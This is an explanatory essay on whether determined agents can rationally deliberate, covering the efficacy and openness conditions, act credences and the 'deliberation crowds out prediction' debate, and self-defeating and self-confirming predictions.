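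The mistake is in the first two steps. If you are fated to recover, it follows that you will recover, but not that you would recover whatever you did. Perhaps you will recover because the doctor comes, and the doctor will come because you call. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus made essentially this reply when he said that calling the doctor may be fated along with the recovery.

Some outcomes are fixed regardless of what a person decides. Kapitan describes a man in a room with a single door, which he believes is locked. The man knows that at 11 a.m. it will either be flung open or stay locked, and that he cannot influence which. Deliberating about whether to open it at 11 really would waste his time. Other outcomes, like the robot's route, are fixed through the decision itself. The lazy argument depends on treating these outcomes like the door.

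As Kapitan pointed out in reply to Ginet, determinism does not make choices ineffective. If a determinist stopped deliberating because she thought the result was fixed, her stopping would be one of the causes of what happened next, and she would probably choose worse.

A more recent form of the worry, found in an introduction to Kapitan's paper, is that thinking hard about what to do may have no point "if all the thinking is settled in advance". But if it is settled that a woman will think carefully about a job offer and turn it down, her thinking is part of what is settled. Nobody has done it for her beforehand, and she doesn't have the answer until she does it. She also has no other way of getting herself to act on her reasons.

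### Does the condition separate the cases?

Widerker (2019), in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, calls Pereboom's defence the most sophisticated so far. But he argues that Pereboom cannot explain the relevant difference between a case where deliberating would be irrational and one that Pereboom would consider suitable for rational deliberation.

Such a gap could arise from the phrase "under normal conditions". If "normal" means that doors open when people turn the handle, the man in the room can believe that he would normally leave by whichever door he judged best. He then meets the efficacy condition, which no longer explains what is wrong with his deliberating. If "normal" instead covers the conditions he believes he is actually in, he fails the condition, as he should. But then the millionaire may fail it too, because she suspects that she will give less than she judges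 best.

Pereboom therefore needs a reading of his condition on which locked doors rule out deliberation but some cases of weakness of will don't. Nelkin's idea of making a difference provides one. The millionaire may doubt that she will give as much as she should, but she can still think that she will give more if she concludes that she should give more. The man in the room believes that his preference for the garden has no effect on which door will let him out. An ordinary determinist, like the millionaire, can think that what she concludes will affect what she does. So the objection that Pereboom can't explain the difference has some force against the wording of his condition, but much less against the idea behind it.

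This difference matters, even though the man and the determinist both believe that one of their options is closed, because people deliberate in order to act on the better reasons. If the determinist thinks more carefully about whether to take the bus or walk, she is more likely to get home in the better way. However carefully the man in the room thinks about gardens and streets, he is no more likely to reach the one he prefers.

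### Betty and the neuroscientists

Cohen accepts that the efficacy condition deals with the locked-door case. But he offers another case in which, he thinks, the deliberator meets every condition deliberation-compatibilists have proposed and still can't deliberate rationally.

Betty believes she has two buttons in front of her. If she presses the left one, she gets $1,000, and if she presses the right one, the money goes to the charity Oxfam. She has debts and badly wants the money, but she thinks Oxfam would use it to help people far worse off. She knows she often acts selfishly, though not always.

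Betty also believes that a team of neuroscientists has tossed a coin to settle which button she will press. While she deliberates, they will briefly strengthen or weaken her selfish tendencies by remote control. She will decide to press the left button and press it if they strengthen these tendencies, and the right button if they weaken them. They won't alter her judgement about what she has most reason to do. They will intervene even if she would have pressed the selected button anyway, and she doesn't know which button that is.

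Cohen supports his verdict that Betty can't rationally deliberate with a principle he calls Causal Influence. Suppose a person believes all of the following:

- Someone else will do one of two things, and not both.
- She cannot causally contribute to that person's doing either one.
- One of the two, together with the laws of nature, is enough to make a certain event happen.
- The other, together with the laws of nature, is enough to make it not happen.

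Then, according to the principle, she can't rationally deliberate about whether to permit the event. Cohen's example is Alex, who is watching a live billiards match on television. Which ball goes into a pocket depends on whether the player strikes the cue ball to the left or to the right. Alex obviously can't deliberate about which ball to permit to go in. Cohen thinks Betty is in the same position with respect to the neuroscientists.

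He then moves from Betty's strange situation to an ordinary one in four steps. Her beliefs about the buttons stay the same, and she never knows which one she will press. Only her belief about what determines her choice changes:

1. Neuroscientists will manipulate her while she deliberates.
2. Neuroscientists tossed a coin long ago and programmed her at the start of her life to press one particular button.
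3. Her community's training practices, which ended before she was able to resist them, shaped her reasoning so that in these circumstances she will press one particular button.
4. Determinism is true, and she is an ordinary person with a normal upbringing whose own reasoning will cause her to press one particular button.

Cohen finds no relevant difference between any case and the next. So if Betty can't rationally deliberate in the first, she can't in the fourth, and neither can any other determinist. He thinks the best explanation is that in all four cases Betty believes that factors beyond her control determine what she does. More precisely, he suggests that a rational deliberator must not believe that she isn't the source of her action, in a sense of "source" that determinism excludes. He modelled his argument on Pereboom's argument that people in a deterministic world are not morally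 responsible, and he thinks that either both arguments succeed or neither does.

Betty probably does not meet the efficacy condition in the first case. Cohen considers the four combinations of what she might judge and what the neuroscientists might do. If they strengthen her selfishness, she presses the left button, whichever she judges best. If they weaken it, she presses the right button either way. So her judgement has no more effect on which button she presses than the man's preference has on the locks.

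Cohen says that the woman still meets Pereboom's condition, because it only concerns normal circumstances and she believes that hers aren't normal. But when he explains why the man in the room fails the condition, he counts the man's actual circumstances as normal. If normal circumstances can include a locked door, it is unclear why they can't include the neuroscientists.

He also considers a weaker condition, on which Betty only has to believe that she *might* do what she judges best. She meets it, since the coin may have landed the right way. But the man meets it too, since he might happen to prefer the unlocked door. The condition therefore can't explain the two-door case, and a deliberation-compatibilist has no reason to adopt it.

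Cohen also compares Betty to Brian, who is supervising a children's birthday party. Brian thinks he ought to help a friend move furniture that evening, and he can deliberate about helping even though he suspects that by then he may have become too selfish to do it. Cohen argues that a burst of selfishness is as much a part of someone's deliberation when a neuroscientist causes it as when a tiring party does. That may be right, but Brian believes only that his resolve may fail, whereas Betty believes that weighing her debts against Oxfam's work will have no effect on what she presses.

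This gives a determinist a way to reject Cohen's series of cases without claiming that it matters whether other people are behind the manipulation. Cohen has a good reply to that claim, which is that it would be odd if Betty could start deliberating as soon as she came to believe that the neuroscientists were philosophical zombies, which behave like people but have no consciousness. In the fourth case, but not the first, Betty can believe that she will press whichever button she judges best. Where in the series this changes depends on details that Cohen leaves open, such as whether the programming in the second case works through her judgement or overrides it.

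### Caruso's reply

Caruso grants that Betty meets the conditions and that her beliefs are consistent, and argues that she can rationally deliberate in all four cases. His main point is that the causes of Betty's pressing a button pass through her decisions, whereas the causes of a ball's going into a pocket never pass through Alex's. He agrees that nobody can rationally deliberate about something they believe they can't causally influence, but says that Betty does have influence over the button.

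Cohen anticipated this reply. He admits that one could add an exception to Causal Influence for events that concern the deliberator's own decisions, but he considers this ad hoc and describes the result as a stalemate. Caruso seems to have the stronger argument, because the principle rests on the billiards example, which lacks the feature in dispute.

Suppose an engineer gives the robot an estimate of 4 for one corridor and 6 for the other, tossing a coin to decide which corridor gets which. The robot can't influence the engineer, and the engineer's action, together with the laws and the rest of the situation, fixes the route. The robot's comparison of the corridors still turns the estimates into a route, and it leads the robot to the corridor with the lower estimate. Yet by Cohen's reasoning, the robot couldn't sensibly make that comparison.

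Caruso's own account of the influence deliberation needs is less convincing. He requires only that the causes run through the agent's "agential structures" and that the action result from her decision. Betty meets this requirement in the first case. But she also expects to press whichever button the coin picked, even after working out which one is better. The efficacy condition, on the reading that explains the two-door case, implies that she can't rationally deliberate, which is more plausible. As Cohen notes, even Nelkin, who agrees with Caruso about determinism, thinks that people who learn they will be manipulated in a similar way can't rationally deliberate.

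In a harder version of the case, the neuroscientists also change Betty's judgement, so that she always presses the button she considers best. She would then meet the efficacy condition, but many people would probably still feel that something was wrong, and there is a reason for this that doesn't depend on determinism. Betty would know that a coin toss had settled her conclusion, so she would have no reason to trust it. An ordinary determinist needn't think this about her own conclusions, because the causes of her judgement can include the facts about her debts and about what Oxfam does with its money.

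Cohen's argument also depends on what he means by "rational". He assumes that determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise, and he counts a deliberator as rational only if she has no false belief about this. Chevarie-Cossette rejects this standard and thinks that people can reasonably believe compatibilism even if it is false.

The remaining disagreement is about what it takes to be the source of an action. Caruso distinguishes a weak sense, in which the action results from the agent's own decision, from "ultimate" sourcehood, which determinism excludes. He thinks that free will needs ultimate sourcehood but deliberation needs only the weak kind. Cohen had already objected that views of this kind can have a surprising consequence, namely that someone could rationally deliberate about what to do while knowing that it wasn't up to her. That sounds odd, but much of the oddity comes from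 taking "it isn't up to her" to mean that her decision makes no difference, which Caruso's determinist doesn't believe.

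## Can an agent assign a probability to its own choice while choosing?

The restaurant regular who has always ordered fish may think he is 95% likely to order it again tonight. Because he isn't certain, he can still meet the openness condition. But some philosophers deny that he can sensibly assign any probability to his choice while he is making up his mind, though the waiter can assign one. Their slogan, that deliberation crowds out prediction, comes from Isaac Levi.

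In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi replies to Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and separates a weak thesis from a strong one.

- Weak thesis: a person who is choosing among some options must not be certain that she will take a given one, or that she will not.
- Strong thesis: she should not assign any probability at all to her taking it. In other words, she should have no act credences.

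On either thesis, she may still be certain that she will take one or another of the options. Levi states the weak thesis in terms of full belief, because an event can have probability 0 without being impossible. (An infinite run of fair coin tosses might, in principle, never settle down to half heads.)

The weak thesis is close to Pereboom's openness condition, and the dispute is mainly about the strong one. Spohn (1977) wrote that probably anyone would find it absurd for a person to have probabilities for things under his control. Alan Hájek quotes this remark in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) and replies that he does not find it absurd. He points out that a deliberator is uncertain about what she will do and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty, so anyone who rules out credences about one's own acts needs an argument for doing so.

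### Betting on one's own order

The best-known argument for the ban starts from the idea that a person's betting shows her credences. If she would pay at most 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.7. Her betting rate is the most she would pay divided by the prize.

Suppose that fish is worth 10 to the diner and lamb is worth 8. A friend offers him a bet that costs p and pays 5 if he orders lamb, all in the same units. He now has four combinations to choose from:

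| | Refuse the bet | Take the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Order fish | 10 | 10 − p |
| Order lamb | 8 | 13 − p |

Without the bet, he can get at most 10. If he takes the bet and orders lamb, he gets 13 − p, which is more than 10 whenever p is below 3. He would therefore pay any price below 3, which makes his betting rate 3/5, or 0.6. If lamb were worth only 6 to him, the bottom right entry would be 11 − p, his limit would be 1 and his rate would be 0.2.

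These rates depend on how much he likes lamb, so we can't infer from them how likely he thinks he is to order it. A waiter who thinks there is a 5% chance of lamb would pay at most 0.25 for the same bet. The diner may agree with the waiter about the 5%, but he would still pay up to 3, because for him the bet is a bribe to order lamb. A bigger prize also raises his rate. If the bet paid 100, he would pay up to 98 for it, a rate of 0.98.

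His rate for a bet on fish is 1, because he prefers fish anyway and so comes out ahead at any price below the prize. Since he won't order both dishes, his probabilities for fish and lamb can't add up to more than 1, but his betting rates of 1 and 0.6 add up to 1.6.

In 1926 Frank Ramsey set out to measure degrees of belief by people's choices among gambles. In his theory, having a credence consists in being disposed to choose some gambles over others. But a gamble on the choice a person is now making just adds a fixed prize to one of her options. Liu and Price (2019) show in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that, on Ramsey's theory, she therefore can't have act credences, which are credences about what she is now choosing to do. Gambles on what she will do next month are unproblematic, as Ramsey himself noticed.

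Critics of the thesis mostly accept the arithmetic but reject the link between credences and bets. Rabinowicz, quoted by Liu and Price, says that when being offered a bet would change how likely we think an event is, our betting rate no longer gives our probability for it. It doesn't follow that we have no probability for it. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. But if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he imagines he would still be awake at 5 a.m., pounding his pillow. The decision theorist James Joyce similarly says the argument shows only that act credences are hard to measure.

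This reply seems right. A hot thermometer in a thimble of water gives a wrong reading, but the water had a temperature beforehand. There are also signs of act credences that don't involve betting. Hájek's diner, while choosing his wine, can judge that he is more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to have both than to drink a shot of petrol.

### Levi's argument about options

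Levi doesn't claim that act credences are incoherent in themselves. He argues that if they do the normal work of credences, which includes fixing betting rates, they make the theory of rational choice pointless. Applied to the diner, the argument goes like this:

1. He prefers fish, so his betting rate for fish is 1.
2. If his credences fix his betting rates, he is certain that he will order fish.
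3. An option that he is certain not to take is no longer an option for him. So lamb is no longer an option.
4. Fish is then his only option, and the rule "choose the best option" has nothing to exclude.

The same would happen in every choice, so a rational agent's options would be exactly the ones the rule permits. Levi admits that this is not contradictory, but calls it "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". To avoid it, he gives up act credences.

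Rabinowicz objected to the first step. The diner may be willing to pay for the bet on fish together with ordering fish, but that doesn't show what he would pay for the bet alone. Levi replied that someone who is still choosing can always combine the bet with an order, so he never faces the bet alone. He would face it alone only if he had no control over the order, and then he wouldn't be deliberating.

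Hájek also objects that a rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally, and that even if she is, she may not know yet which option is the rational one. The delivery robot is in this position before it compares its two estimates. Levi could reply that he means an ideal agent, who sees the best option at once. Hájek jokes that the thesis would then be that "rationality crowds out deliberation", since such an agent has no need to deliberate.

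He also thinks that step 3 uses "option" in an odd sense, since a man who is certain that he will order the red wine is still able to order the white. But step 3 is correct if "option" means "open to the agent", because something the man is certain he won't do is not epistemically possible for him.

The problem with the argument seems to be its timing. The diner's betting rate can be 1 only after he has compared the dishes and found that he prefers fish. By then, unsurprisingly, only fish is open to him, and the rule wasn't pointless, because he used it to exclude lamb. While he is still comparing the dishes, he has no settled preference, and so no betting rate of 1 to turn into certainty. Levi has given a good reason to accept the weak thesis, but not the strong one.

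### Whether act credences do any work

Spohn also argued that even if act credences exist, they are no use to someone who is choosing. To work out what an option is worth, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability given that option, then adds the results. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the lamb will be good, worth 9, and a 20% chance that it will be tough, worth 4. Then lamb is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8. The probability that the diner will order lamb is not part of the calculation, so lamb is worth 8 whether he puts that probability at 5% or 50%.

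Joyce thinks that people do have act credences, but he agrees that it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". A man might order fish to prove his own forecast right, but Liu and Price note that his reason would then be that he made the forecast.

Hájek replies that credences have other uses, above all recording what we are uncertain about. He imagines deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence that he will go to Iraq, he can't have one that she will worry either. Similarly, if he believes that he will choose the same dinner next Tuesday as tonight, he loses his credence about next Tuesday's dinner while he is deciding on tonight's. The strong thesis therefore leaves a person without credences about many things besides her present choice.

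He also lists theories that use act credences:

- In some parts of game theory, all the players know how probable each player's acts are, which includes their own. One such theory also has them allow for the small chance that their own hand will slip.
- Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a process in which a person keeps revising her act credences. She raises her credence in any option that looks better than her present state of indecision, then calculates again, until one option has a probability close to 1.
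- Frank Arntzenius has a similar model, except that deliberation can end with the credences still somewhere in the middle.

Levi knows about the game theory results but concludes instead that they are doubtful, so the list won't persuade someone who already accepts the strong thesis. How much the credences matter in Skyrms's model also depends on the case. Suppose fish is worth 10 to the diner and the other dish is worth 8. If he starts at 50% for each, his state of indecision is worth 9. Fish is worth more than that, so he raises its probability, say to 80%. His indecision is now worth 9.6, which is still less than 10, so he raises the probability of fish again. At every step, his credences only follow a comparison that the values of the two dishes had already settled.

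Act credence can be useful, though, when the value of an option depends on how likely the person is to take it. Suppose a girl is playing hide-and-seek with a brother who knows her well. The more confident she becomes that she will hide in the attic, the more she expects him to look there, and the better the cellar seems. Spohn's claim therefore seems true of ordinary choices like the diner's, but not of all choices. Levi would disagree, since he denies that Newcomb's problem, the most famous case with a predictor, is a proper decision problem.

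Joyce gives act credences a more basic role. As the diner comes to favor the fish, he becomes more confident that he will decide on it, and his decision is complete when he is certain that he will. Joyce says that such beliefs are self-fulfilling, which distinguishes them from wishful thinking. If the diner's confidence that he will decide on fish helps to bring that decision about, the confidence provides its own evidence. Ratoff (2024) goes further, defending the view that intentions simply are beliefs about what one will do.

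### How much of this is about words?

Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi hardly disagree. What Joyce calls a belief about one's decision is what Ramsey would have called a half-formed intention. Levi never denied that deliberators have such intentions, only that they can have credences about their choice based on ordinary evidence, such as their past behaviour. Joyce accepts that a deliberator may legitimately ignore such evidence.

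The word "agent" is just as unclear. Suppose the diner's phone calculates from his restaurant bookings that he is 95% likely to order fish. Whether an agent at the table now has an act credence depends on whether the phone counts as part of the diner.

In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price also argue that the gaps are harmless. They imagine a detective, Marple, who until lunchtime was 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking about it. A constable who reported that Marple is 75% confident would mislead people, because she is between credences. Liu and Price suggest that deliberation is a similar kind of updating.

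But the comparison doesn't fit the diner very well. Marple's 75% is out of date because it leaves out what she found at lunch. The diner knew all along that he would read the menu and think about it, as he always does. His 95% is a forecast of how that thinking will end, so starting to think doesn't make it out of date.

Liu and Price have a deeper argument, drawn from Richard Moran's work on what he calls transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you answer by considering whether it is raining, not by examining your own mind. Similarly, you normally answer the question "What am I going to do?" by considering what to do.

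Liu and Price give the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision, and she can charge him for the toast if he says yes, while the second calls for a forecast. One morning she instead asks whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to order it today. Liu and Price think the second question now just repeats the first. They conclude that while people are deciding, they can know what they will do only by deciding, and that this isn't merely because they can't think about two things at once.

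Yet the guest could reply, "I haven't decided, but I nearly always have it." This ordinary reply uses evidence to answer whether he will have it, and leaves open whether to have it. Liu and Price could say that he is reporting an earlier credence rather than a present one, but then the disagreement really would be about the word "credence". Transparency explains why the guest can't substitute his forecast for a decision, but it gives him no reason to abandon the forecast.

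Pamela Hieronymi, in her 2026 draft *Prediction and Decision*, reaches a similar conclusion and takes it much further. She thinks that "Will I do it?" and "Shall I do it?" are different questions, which people answer with different reasons, and that someone can answer the first before she answers the second. In one of her cases, a woman is thinking about adopting a child, and her best friend, whose judgement she trusts, is confident that she will. "Yes, I know I will," the woman admits. But she hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend predicts she will. As she comes to see them that way, she doesn't need to set the prediction aside, and will probably think her friend knows her well.

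Hieronymi concludes that even certainty does not prevent someone from deciding. In her view, the future is open in the sense that matters if it depends on the decision. She contrasts the woman with someone who has a 30% chance of developing a fatal genetic illness and can do nothing to affect it. That person is uncertain whether the illness will develop, but has no decision to make about it.

If she is right, even the weak thesis is false, and people can make decisions when only one option is epistemically possible for them. But it is doubtful that the woman is certain in Levi's sense, which would mean that not adopting is no longer a serious possibility for her. If she came across a strong reason against adopting, she would presumably start to doubt her friend's prediction, and it is hard to see how she could weigh that reason seriously while treating the matter as settled. The case is much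 more convincing as an example of very high confidence, which is enough to count against the strong thesis.

### Bad odds

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks that easy choices, such as fish or lamb, hide the real problem. Following work by Berislav Marušić, she describes someone considering running a marathon. He has kept about 30% of his past resolutions to exercise, so he puts his chance of sticking to the training at 30%. In a second case, he is sure to train but has a 30% chance of getting a place in the race through a lottery.

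A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. Vavova thinks the runner should see them differently, because he controls whether he trains but not whether he wins the lottery. If he treated his training like a lottery, he would be mistaken about what he controls, and he might bring about his own failure. Her position is between Levi's and Hájek's, since she thinks deliberation complicates prediction but does not crowd it out. The runner can have a credence that he will fail, though it has a different significance for him than for the bookmaker. He should use that credence, just as a smoker who knows how hard it is to quit should arrange some support first.

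The nature of the difference is less clear. Vavova suggests that the runner might be allowed a credence in success higher than 30%, since the matter is up to him. That looks like wishful thinking, because his earlier resolutions were up to him too, and he kept 30% of them. She also suggests that he should treat the 30% as a less reliable estimate, but this has the same weakness unless something has changed since his earlier attempts.

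It seems better to let him keep the 30% forecast and consider how he can use it. He can improve his odds of training, though not his odds in the lottery, by finding a partner who will knock on his door at six, for example. He then treats the forecast as one of the facts in his planning, and his plan may make it false.

People can also use predictions about themselves as excuses. Stephen White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), argues that the usual objections don't support a complete ban on using self-predictions in deliberation, but he wants to limit their use. Hieronymi discusses White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre tells a friend's secret now to impress some people, reasoning that he will let it out sooner or later anyway. In another version, he tells it now because he expects that he would otherwise let it out when it would do more harm. In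 the first version, unlike the second, he uses his own weakness to get something he would otherwise have to give up, though his prediction is the same in both.

### Is a 5% option still open?

The diner thinks it 95% likely that he will reject the lamb. Lamb is still epistemically possible for him, because 5% is not zero and he doesn't treat the matter as settled. So it is open to him as long as he takes it to depend on his decision. The figure of 5% doesn't tell us whether he does, because he could arrive at it in very different ways. Leaving ties aside, the probability that he has lamb is the sum of two products:

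- the probability that he judges lamb best, times the probability that he has lamb if he does;
- the probability that he judges fish best, times the probability that he has lamb if he does.

Suppose he thinks it 95% likely that he will prefer the fish, but knows that he will get whatever he prefers. Then the sum is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. Now suppose that he is equally likely to prefer either dish, but his host has already ordered for the table and picks lamb one time in twenty. Then the sum is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05. His act credence is the same in both cases, but in the second his judgement makes no difference to what he eats, so he is in the position of the man in the room with two doors. Lamb is open to him only when he orders for himself, and it would still be open if he thought it 99% likely that he would reject it.

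An agent that assigns a probability to its own choice has to keep that probability out of its comparison of the options. Suppose a delivery robot chooses a corridor by comparing estimated travel times, and its log shows that it took corridor A on 95 of its last 100 trips. Its program could use the log to tell the people at the far end which door to watch. But if the program skipped the comparison and chose A because of the log, it would send the robot the slower way on the first day that a crowd in corridor A raised the estimated time there from 4 minutes to 9.

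## Why can a determined choice be unpredictable to the one who makes it?

To predict the delivery robot's route, an engineer needs the map, the code and enough time to run the code. If she lacks the map, more data would solve the problem. If she has everything but her computer is slower than the robot's, the robot will set off before she has her answer, and a faster computer would solve the problem. Neither helps if the robot's program receives her prediction and uses it to choose a corridor, because the prediction is then one of the causes of the route.

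Someone making up her own mind faces all of these obstacles. She knows little about the state of her brain, she can't easily work out what she will decide before she finishes deliberating, and she can react to any prediction she makes about herself. Still, it doesn't follow that her choice is objectively open.

### A device that does the opposite

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green light and a red light. The box takes in a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one, so no prediction it receives can be true. A beginner could program it, and it needs no randomness.

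The box is still predictable. An engineer who hears the announcement "green" can write "red" on a card and be right every time, as long as she doesn't feed the card to the box.

Philosophers have argued about such devices since Michael Scriven wrote about them in 1965. They seem paradoxical because a predictor who knew the laws and the complete past of a deterministic world should never be wrong. Ismael explains that the announcer has to predict his own announcement before he can predict the flash. If he expects to announce green, he can work out that the box will flash red, so he should announce red. But then the box will flash green, and so on. Extra computing power doesn't help, because every calculation of the flash depends on what he announces.

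Most choosers are not like the box. Suppose a diner's reaction to a forecast is fully determined, and he will order either fish or lamb. There are only four ways he can respond:

| The diner's response | If he hears "fish" | If he hears "lamb" | Announced forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always orders fish | Fish | Fish | "Fish" |
| Always orders lamb | Lamb | Lamb | "Lamb" |
| Orders what he hears | Fish | Lamb | Both |
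| Orders the other dish | Lamb | Fish | Neither |

Only the contrarian in the last row makes every announced forecast false. A silent observer who knows how the diner responds and what he has heard can predict his order in all four cases.

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell uses the example of a contrarian to suggest that a free agent's choices can't always be predicted, even with full information about him and no randomness in how he decides. Unlike the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, her claim allows people to predict their own choices some of the time, but it also covers predictions that other people make.

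In her example, a machine predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see the prediction. Bob, a rebel, is going to see it. If the machine gives a probability of 50% or more that he will do something, he won't do it. If it gives less than 50%, he will. Askell shows that three assumptions can't all be true:

- Some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
- Some process, when given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
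- Someone successfully combines the two, so that the rebellious process receives the prediction.

In the similar puzzle of a time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather, people usually conclude that he must somehow fail, which amounts to giving up the second assumption. In Bob's case, Askell is willing to give up the first instead. She adds that this limit on prediction may not be very worrying, since it arises where the prediction affects the thing predicted.

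That seems right, but the limit is narrower than her wording suggests. A researcher who sees the machine show Bob "80%" can privately predict that he won't do it. The argument also doesn't depend on Bob's freedom, because it is just as hard to correctly tell the box with two lights what it will do.

### Forecasts that confirm themselves

Bob's behaviour changes abruptly at 50%, but if the response to a forecast varies smoothly, at least one forecast will still be right after it is announced.

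Let q be the announced probability that a box will flash green, and let r(q) be the probability of green after the box receives q as input. A forecast confirms itself if r(q) = q. Suppose the box uses a random number generator to flash green with probability 1 − q. If someone announces 0.8, the probability of green becomes 0.2, and if someone announces 0.3, it becomes 0.7. But if someone announces 0.5, the probability of green is also 0.5, so the forecast is correct.

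In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about economic ones, argued that public predictions can be correct even though people react to them. For a single probability, the proof is short:

1. Consider the difference r(q) − q, and suppose that r is continuous, which means that it has no jumps.
2. When q is 0, the difference is r(0), which can't be negative.
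3. When q is 1, the difference is r(1) − 1, which can't be positive.
4. A continuous quantity that starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below must equal zero somewhere. At that point r(q) = q.

Suppose a candidate's supporters tend to stay at home when they hear that she is safe, so her chance of winning is 0.9 − 0.5q, where q is the chance a newspaper publishes. If the newspaper gives her a 90% chance, her real chance is 45%. If it gives her 60%, her real chance is also 60%.

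The proof doesn't apply to Bob, because the probability that he acts is 1 for any forecast below 0.5 and 0 for any other, so it never equals the forecast. No deterministic chooser who reacts to forecasts can meet the condition. Given the chooser's complete state, r(q) is always either 0 or 1, so it can change only by jumping. The result is useful where there is real chance, where the forecaster is uncertain about how people will react, or where the forecast concerns a large crowd. Each voter may switch as abruptly as Bob, but if they switch at different forecasts, the vote share will change gradually.

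A self-confirming forecast can also be uninformative. For the box that responds with 1 − q, the self-confirming forecast is 0.5, which doesn't help predict which light will flash.

### MacKay's sheet of paper

In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), the brain scientist Donald MacKay imagined a "super-scientist" who can see everything in a man's brain and calculate what will happen next. If the scientist already knows how the man will decide, the man's decision may seem unreal. MacKay responded by asking what would happen if the scientist wrote down a description of the man's brain and the man believed it.

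If the description covers the man's breathing, reading it may excite him and change the rate. But the scientist can allow for this. If reading a rate of x breaths a minute would make him breathe at 10 + x/3, she can write down 15, and he will breathe at 15. The difficulty arises when the description covers the part of his brain that will store it. To allow for the effect of reading it, she would have to describe a brain that already contained it. MacKay concludes that the man would be wrong to believe what she has written, because his believing it would make it out of date.

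He later expressed this by saying that such descriptions have no claim to the agent's "unconditional assent". MacKay (1970), in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, explains that a statement has a claim to unconditional assent if anyone who accepts the theory and data behind it is logically committed to it. Astronomers' predictions of eclipses meet this condition. The scientist's prediction does not logically commit the man in this way, although an onlooker who keeps quiet may be right to accept it. According to MacKay, the man would be right to believe that he has a decision to make and that it won't be made unless he makes it.

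In 1960, an audience member suggested a way round this. The scientist might calculate that if she tells the man he will choose porridge, he will choose prunes to defy her. So she writes down "prunes" and tells him "porridge". MacKay replied that she can't claim the man ought to believe what she tells him, and that her real prediction would stop being reliable if she told it to him.

The argument shows more convincingly that the man can't accept a full description of his brain than that he can't accept a prediction of his choice. Suppose he reads "you will order fish", believes it and orders fish. The old description of his memory is now wrong, but the prediction was right. MacKay could answer that the man still wasn't committed to the prediction, because he might have ordered lamb if he had rejected it. This answer works for people whose choice depends on how they respond to the prediction,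 but not for a diner who orders fish whatever he hears. Given that diner's data, he and the waiter are equally committed to expecting him to order fish.

MacKay also says that the description isn't strictly "true", since a truth is something anyone would be right to believe. But "Anna has never thought about tulips" can be true even though Anna couldn't believe it without making it false. It seems better to say that the scientist's description is true until the man believes it, so he can't use it to predict his own choice.

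### Answers that can't be wrong

Ismael calls the effect a prediction has on what it predicts "interference". People can ignore it when they forecast the tides, but not when they publish an election poll or trade shares. It is unavoidable when someone predicts her own decision, and Ismael thinks it can be an advantage.

Suppose someone asks a computer, "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?" It can't answer correctly, since "yes" and "no" would both be false. But if the question is "What answer are you about to display?", whatever it displays will be correct. Ismael thinks "What will I decide?" is like this second question. If a woman decides to walk home, she can't be wrong about what she decides, so she is free to pick the answer whose effects she prefers. By deciding, she also learns something new about the future, such as that she will probably get wet. How much she learns depends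 on how reliably she carries out her decisions. Ismael expects a decision to raise her right hand to be more effective than a decision about how much to exercise this month.

David Velleman defended a related idea in 1989 under the name "epistemic freedom". Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates it with Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading and is drawn to both. Velleman thinks that people also have a standing desire to know what they are doing, which inclines them to do what they expect to do. If Tamsin comes to believe that she will go to bed, this added inclination may be enough to make her go, and the same is true of staying up. She can therefore affirm either without risk of error. Velleman holds that when she knows such a belief will make itself true, the belief is her decision.

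The box with two lights makes every announcement false, while Tamsin can make either of two announcements true. Velleman thinks that she has this freedom even if all the evidence together proves that she will go to bed, because she would still be right if she affirmed that she would stay up. He suggests that people mistake this licence to affirm different things for a real possibility of doing different things. (If she had evidence that somebody had glued her to the armchair, she would lose the licence to affirm that she will go to bed.)

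Fernandes groups Velleman with Ismael and Joyce, who both hold that a decision is a belief about what one is deciding. On all these accounts, evidence about what Tamsin will do doesn't constrain her decision. Levi and Kapitan instead explain her sense of freedom partly by her ignorance. If Tamsin's partner, who is always right about these things, tells her that she will go to bed, and she believes him, then she can still sensibly deliberate about it on Velleman's account, but not on an ignorance account, where her taking the answer as settled rules out deliberation.

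Fernandes thinks that accounts like Velleman's fail for several reasons. One is that a belief Tamsin forms simply because she trusts her partner may also be the deciding factor in making itself true. She would then have epistemic freedom over an ordinary belief based on evidence, so this freedom can't explain why decisions in particular seem free.

Her more serious objection is that a belief can be justified once someone has it even if they weren't justified in forming it. Tamsin's son Carlo has noticed that he always gets the Christmas present he expects, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If he believes he will get a toy bear, he will get one. But until he believes it, he has no more reason to expect a bear than a train, and it would be wishful thinking to pick one and believe he will get it.

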